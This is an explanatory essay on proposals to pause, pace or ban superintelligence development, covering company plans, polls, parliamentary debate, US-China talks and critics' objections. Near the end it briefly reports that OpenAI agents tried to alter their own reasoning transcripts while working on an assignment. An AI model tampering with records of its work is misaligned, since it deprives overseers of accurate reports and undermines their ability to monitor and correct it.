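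On 30 November both Amodei and OpenAI published more detailed proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and let the government block training or release. David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb its costs and small ones can't. His objection applies more strongly to audits and evaluators than to a compute limit set far above what small companies could afford.

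OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold of ability, starting with proof that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI would measure ability mainly by perplexity, a measure of prediction error. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same on it, so the limits would depend heavily on the other tests OpenAI wants to use. OpenAI's limit could also be well above human ability. A prohibition would keep AI from greatly surpassing people, whereas Altman expects society to decide "how much smarter than people" AI may become.

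| Proposal | Who would enforce it | What would happen to a project to build superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nobody yet | It continues while governments develop ways to slow it |
| Amodei's first plan, September 2026 | Companies at first, then governments | It continues more slowly, with outside evaluators watching |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Each company | It continues under the company's own controls |
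| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | US government | It continues with a wait at each step, unless the government blocks it |
| OpenAI's principles, November 2026 | Shared standards, with no enforcer named | It continues up to the limit then in force |
| Prohibition in the 2025 Statement | Governments | It stops until scientists and the public accept it |

### Whether slowing down only postpones the danger

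Miotti argues that pacing would do nothing about the threat of extinction, because the companies would still reach superintelligence. To estimate how long a waiting period might delay them, suppose that each generation of models takes 120 days to develop and depends on help from the one before, and that superintelligence is ten generations away. Without a waiting period, it would arrive after 1,200 days, or 3.3 years. With a wait of 60 to 90 days in each generation, it would arrive after 1,800 to 2,100 days, or 4.9 to 5.8 years. The delay would be at most 1.6 to 2.5 years, because a company could keep working with its older models while it waited.

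Amodei thinks even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. He considers the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 pointless, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He says researchers can learn a lot from today's models. Miotti sees no technical solution in sight for controlling AI much smarter than people, so he expects the problem to remain unsolved when the extra time runs out.

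The two plans differ most if Miotti is right. Under a prohibition the companies would keep waiting, but under a timed delay they would go ahead after 90 days whether or not anyone had learned to control what they were building. Amodei's proposed power to block training would remove much of this difference if a government used it whenever the evidence was unclear. That would be close to a ban, except that officials would decide case by case instead of applying a fixed limit.

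### Why the companies keep going

Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason is AI's benefits. He expects it to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. OpenAI also cites medicine and scientific discovery, and considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

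A ban on superintelligence alone would preserve some of these benefits, because existing models already help researchers, and protein-structure programs need little compute. But Amodei's hopes for medicine probably depend on something like his "country of geniuses", which most versions of the ban would forbid. The harm from delayed cures could be very large if he is right about both the benefits and the safety of such systems.

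He also fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first. He worries about domestic competitors too, because he regards six weeks as a "very substantial" delay when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI says its pause in September came at "a real competitive cost". Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks these competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

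Supporters of an agreement reply that this is a coordination problem, in which everyone does something they would gladly stop doing if the others stopped too. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature on the July letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". An example with invented scores shows what an agreement would have to change. Suppose each company gives a score of 1 to stopping alone, 2 to everyone building, 3 to everyone stopping, and 4 to building alone after its rivals have stopped. Building then scores one point more whatever the others do, so everyone builds and gets 2, although all would prefer 3.

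If fines or the loss of chip supplies took more than one point off the payoff from cheating, each company would do better to stop as long as its rivals stopped. A company that feared its own superintelligence might value building alone at only 2.5, and it would then need only reliable evidence that the others had stopped, not a penalty. Miotti thinks countries are in this second company's position, because no state gains from a system that could overpower its own security forces. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Philip Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, cites precedents such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he says 98% of the world's nations have ratified.

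The argument applies only to companies that would prefer a general stop to a race. Amodei seems to prefer careful building to both, and no inspection system would change that. A government could still impose the ban on Anthropic by law. A government would also have to be involved in any voluntary deal, because some forms of coordination between companies are, in Amodei's words, "legally challenging". Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing among themselves to hold back their products.

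### Leaders who have offered to stop

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has come closest to saying that he would stop if others did. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said he would advocate a pause in AI development if other companies and countries followed suit, according to Hunt. That condition would be hard to meet because it seems to include China, and advocating a pause is a weaker commitment than promising to join one. In November he endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

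Amodei's condition for stopping doesn't depend on what his rivals do. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and wants every leading company to make the same commitment. Each company judges for itself whether its condition has been met, and has a strong financial incentive to decide that it hasn't.

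In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. The charter's example of a trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Anthropic's forecasts have implied roughly those odds for some time, and the two companies are still competing.

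Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg has made a comparable offer in the current debate. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*, says that some people she has met in the industry want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

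## Who supports a ban on superintelligence alone, and who opposes it?

Some people in the AI industry want someone outside it to stop them, which only governments could do. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence alone think it is modest enough to win over both voters and rival states. People could keep the AI products they use. Politicians who disagree about every other harm from AI could agree on this ban, and governments that distrust each other would share an interest in it because none of them could control a superintelligence.

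### What the public wants to stop

The most direct evidence about voters comes from the Future of Life Institute, which also published the 2025 Statement. Its pollsters surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Expert-level AI meant systems that work on their own and match skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks, such as running a company's strategy for years. The descriptions mentioned both benefits and risks.

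The answers below combine the pollster's figures with those in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025):

| Respondent's view | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
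| Companies should develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

In the poll, 64% would stop superhuman AI, at least for now, but 57% would also stop expert-level AI. Of the people who would stop superhuman AI, only 18% favoured expert-level AI or gave an ambiguous answer about it. They make up about 12% of all adults and are the only ones whose answers match a ban that begins above human level. The others may still want to keep today's chatbots, which can't run a company for years on end. But the poll gives politicians little reason to think voters want a ban on superintelligence alone.

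When the poll came out, Max Tegmark claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", as Hardin reported. His 95% is everyone except the 5% who want companies to go as fast as possible, so it includes the 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business and everyone who was ambiguous or unsure. The 64% is a much fairer measure of support for the Statement.

Respondents could support several policies at once. In the same poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. At least 37% must have supported both, although a pause would also stop slow development.

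Later polls asked about pausing AI development. In September 2026 the progressive firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's plan to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported the plan, including 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. Because the question combined the two measures, the result doesn't show how many people want only the ban. Politico asked only about pausing the development of more advanced models, and 48% favored a pause while 31% favored carrying on, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

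An AP-NORC poll of October 2026 asked about the speed of AI development, and 64% of respondents said it was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A person can think AI is developing too fast and still oppose any ban, so the 64% is not evidence of support for one. About 8 in 10 adults also called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, which is equally consistent with a ban on superintelligence and with Amodei's plan for a slower pace.

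In a September 2026 CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, very few wanted to stop AI completely and many wanted to slow it down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). The United States can do both only if China slows down too. An international limit would therefore suit these respondents better than a national one, if they believed that China would obey it.

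Public support also predates the incidents of 2026. In a September 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. Despite this support, Congress had still not passed such a law three years later.

### A broad coalition with different demands

The coalition behind a ban is unusually broad. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the Statement, and in 2026 Bannon and Sanders headlined the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. In Britain, according to Miotti, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament, from several parties, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt ControlAI's bill. The request came three days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. JD Vance, the US vice president,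 told AI companies that "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

But members of the coalition usually ask for more than the ban in their own demands. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded to that September's UN speeches on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which he now leads. He asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies liable for harm, halt AI that improves itself, and bar companies that can't meet safety requirements from its market. Sanders and Casar tied their ban to a pause. ControlAI has given congressional offices in both parties a draft that prohibits superintelligence and leaves other AI development alone. That draft is a better test of whether a ban on superintelligence alone can win votes as well as signatures.

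### What governments have agreed to

The British government has considered and rejected the idea. On 29 January 2026 Philip Hunt asked ministers in the House of Lords whether they would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, ten members spoke before the minister replied, and five of them wanted a moratorium. Four thought it wouldn't work or feared it would be one-sided. Lord Tarassenko called it "unenforceable", and Baroness Neville-Jones thought it "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because Donald Trump's government was more likely to obstruct it than to help. Only Lord Stevenson objected on principle, saying that nobody should suppress human curiosity.

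Supporters of a moratorium relied on precedents. Hunt cited Mary Warnock's committee, which proposed banning experiments on human embryos older than 14 days, although embryos then survived only two days in the laboratory. This is a good example of a limit that governments can set before anyone can reach it, though no state expected embryo research to help it win a war. Lord Clement-Jones claimed that every country had signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone within two years, but universal ratification took until 2009.

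Lord Markham gave the strongest speech against a ban. He argued that North Korea got nuclear weapons even though building them takes huge plants that other countries can see. He thought superintelligence would need far fewer resources and be easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium would leave it to North Korea or al-Qaeda. With today's methods he is wrong about the resources, because the largest training runs need data centres that are visible from space. Miotti notes in Persuasion that the Federation of American Scientists mapped the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from free satellite images. But Miotti also expects that within a few years the resources needed could become too small for anyone to monitor, and sees this as a reason to agree on a ban before then.

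Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, did not say whether it would seek a moratorium. She said that existing regulators would deal with most AI where people use it, and that Britain's security depends on being competitive. Figueiredo reported that in September the government declined to back Sobel's bill because a ban was not the "right approach". Burnham has since called for a global pact to keep AI under human control, so his government rejects the ban but not an international agreement.

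Trump rejects both. He ruled out all "globalist regulation" of AI in his Shenzhen speech on 19 November and has warned that international rules could hold America back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

He has nevertheless discussed AI with China's president, Xi Jinping. Before the two leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems, according to VOA (2026). Other planned talks concerned misuse. In September, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier had discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working. VOA reported that after the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement included this. None of the reported topics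 is a limit on training compute or AI capabilities.

The military understanding is still some evidence for the argument from shared interest, since both leaders accepted a limit on their own forces, if only in words. Western enforcement of a ban is a bigger obstacle. Miotti wants the West to use its hold over chips to make sure that nobody builds superintelligence. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration to protect their AI supply chains, and China's foreign ministry responded that it opposes "closed, exclusive groupings". Beijing could easily see a ban that relied on those supply chains as another such grouping.

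Whether rivals really share an interest depends on how likely they think it is that someone could control a superintelligence. Suppose, with invented scores, that a government values an obedient superintelligence of its own at 10, a rival's obedient one at −50, one that nobody controls at −100, and a world without any at 0. Let p be the chance that whoever builds it can control it. If an agreement reliably stops everyone else, building one in secret is worth

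10p − 100(1 − p),

which is above 0 only if p is more than about 91%. A government that takes the warnings seriously then has no reason to cheat. But if it expects its rival to build superintelligence anyway, holding back is worth

−50p − 100(1 − p),

which is 60p worse than building it first. The government would therefore build even if it thought control very unlikely. So rivals can share an interest in a ban that works and still race if they doubt that it will, which makes inspection more important than diplomatic goodwill.

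Other governments want international rules but have not asked for a ban on superintelligence. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. At the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to dpa-AFX. Such a framework normally sets conditions for building a technology rather than banning it, though Guterres does want to ban autonomous weapons outright. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the summit that countries should require companies to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before selling in their markets. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. Medium-sized countries could restrict market access without American consent,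 but this would not stop a company from building superintelligence for its own use.

### Speculative danger and lost benefits

In July 2026 Persuasion published a reply to Miotti that treats runaway superintelligence as science fiction. The author finds the claim much more plausible with "save humanity" in place of "destroy humanity," and argues that an AI that could design a deadly virus could also design the vaccine, perhaps even a universal one, so a ban would prevent both. The same systems might also help against asteroids, climate change or famine. The author still wants governments to test and approve the more powerful systems.

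According to the reply, the case for a ban rests on three false beliefs. The first is that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, when it is a collection of different abilities, and a machine that passes the bar exam still can't practise law. The second is that a program that writes better programs is something new, when programmers have used software to translate and improve code since the early days of computing. Any such process also levels off eventually. The third is that machines will develop goals of their own, when users can now read a chatbot's reasoning as it works.

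The point about measurement is a fair criticism of the legal definitions, but a compute limit doesn't depend on measuring intelligence. The comparison with older software is weaker, because a compiler translates what a programmer has already decided, while an AI agent can choose which experiment to run next. Progress will surely level off, but nobody knows whether that will happen below or far above human ability. Reading a model's reasoning is useful only if the record is accurate, and OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own transcripts in July. But those agents were trying to find answers to an assignment, and nothing suggests that they were trying to harm humanity.

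Most of this dispute is about facts, some of which may become clearer as AI takes over more research. But how much risk to accept is a question of values, which no experiment can settle. Lord Strasburger told the House of Lords that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation, but someone with a fatal disease might accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for a faster cure.

### Power to enforce the ban

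Other opponents worry more about how the enforcers would use their powers than about superintelligence itself. To enforce a strict ban, a government has to know where every sizeable group of AI chips is and what its owner uses it for. MIRI's draft would also have governments monitor AI researchers. Whoever grants exceptions to the ban could misuse that power, for instance by secretly continuing its own project while forbidding everyone else's. A treaty meant to last decades would also outlast the governments that promised to use these powers carefully.

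Miotti replies that a ban "does not mean a global regulator", only a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home and make sure nobody else builds it. This answers the fear of a world government but is less reassuring to citizens of weak countries, who would have no vote in the coalition. Guterres said in Barbados that two countries and a few companies hold the capacity to weaponise AI. The MIRI draft would give the United States and China a veto over the rules.

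A better reply is that leaving the companies alone also concentrates power. In the 2025 poll, 65% of respondents rated the power its creator would have as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said the same of human extinction. Both sides therefore want to prevent a small group from controlling everyone else, but they disagree about whether that group is more likely to be a company or an inspectorate.

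Part of this disagreement is about values, since people differ on how much official intrusion they will accept for safety. How much intrusion is needed is a practical question. A higher limit requires less, because inspectors can ignore small clusters of chips. Someone who worries about both superintelligence and surveillance therefore has a reason to prefer a higher limit, even though it leaves a shorter safety margin.

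### Hacking, weapons and jobs

Many people think a ban on superintelligence deals with the wrong danger first. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI is losing his job to self-driving trucks. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't help him, since even MIRI's strict draft allows self-driving vehicles.

Many people share his priorities. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of October 2026, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Voters also worry more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. AI has already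 been used for hacking. Baroness Foster told the Lords that a Chinese state-sponsored cyberattack had used Anthropic's model for 80% to 90% of the work.

Supporters of the narrow aim can reply that Parliament can ban superintelligence and also regulate self-driving trucks, and that a treaty that tried to settle employment policy would never get 20 signatures. Miotti's coalition holds together partly because it avoids those disputes. But legislators have limited time, and a government that had banned a system nobody has built might feel that it had dealt with AI. Casar instead puts more into one bill, which would also halt AI that can develop biochemical weapons or build new AI without people, according to the Orlando Advocate.

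The two camps agree on most of the facts, and few people doubt that hacking and job losses will come before superintelligence, but they weigh the harms differently. People who care most about irreversible harm want to prevent extinction first, while those more concerned with likely and immediate harm think that can wait.

### A full pause instead

Supporters of a full pause think the narrow ban starts too late. In a release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, Sanders said that a driver racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes and not just "ease up on the gas pedal". If nobody can recognise the last safe model, and permitted models can do the research that leads to superintelligence, then companies that keep training better models are still heading towards danger. Representative Ansari says that the pause and the ban she wants "can't wait until 2027". Supporters of a pause can also cite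 the 2025 poll, in which as many people wanted an immediate pause as wanted to hold back superhuman AI.

Supporters of a narrow ban answer that a pause costs more and will lose allies, because defence ministries and businesses that might accept a ban on superintelligence would fight a halt to next year's models. In the CBS poll, voters wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it. A ban could also pass where a pause would fail, and it would be better than nothing even for someone who wanted both. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who expects the current path to end in catastrophe, told the Associated Press that a ban would be "a positive change for the foreseeable future", as the Los Angeles Times reported.

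The factual disagreement between these camps is about how capable a model can be before it becomes dangerous, either by escaping control or by speeding up the research that leads to superintelligence. Both might accept a compute limit as low as MIRI's, because in practice it would work as a pause. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, some of next year's models might be legal, and supporters of a pause would have good reason to object.
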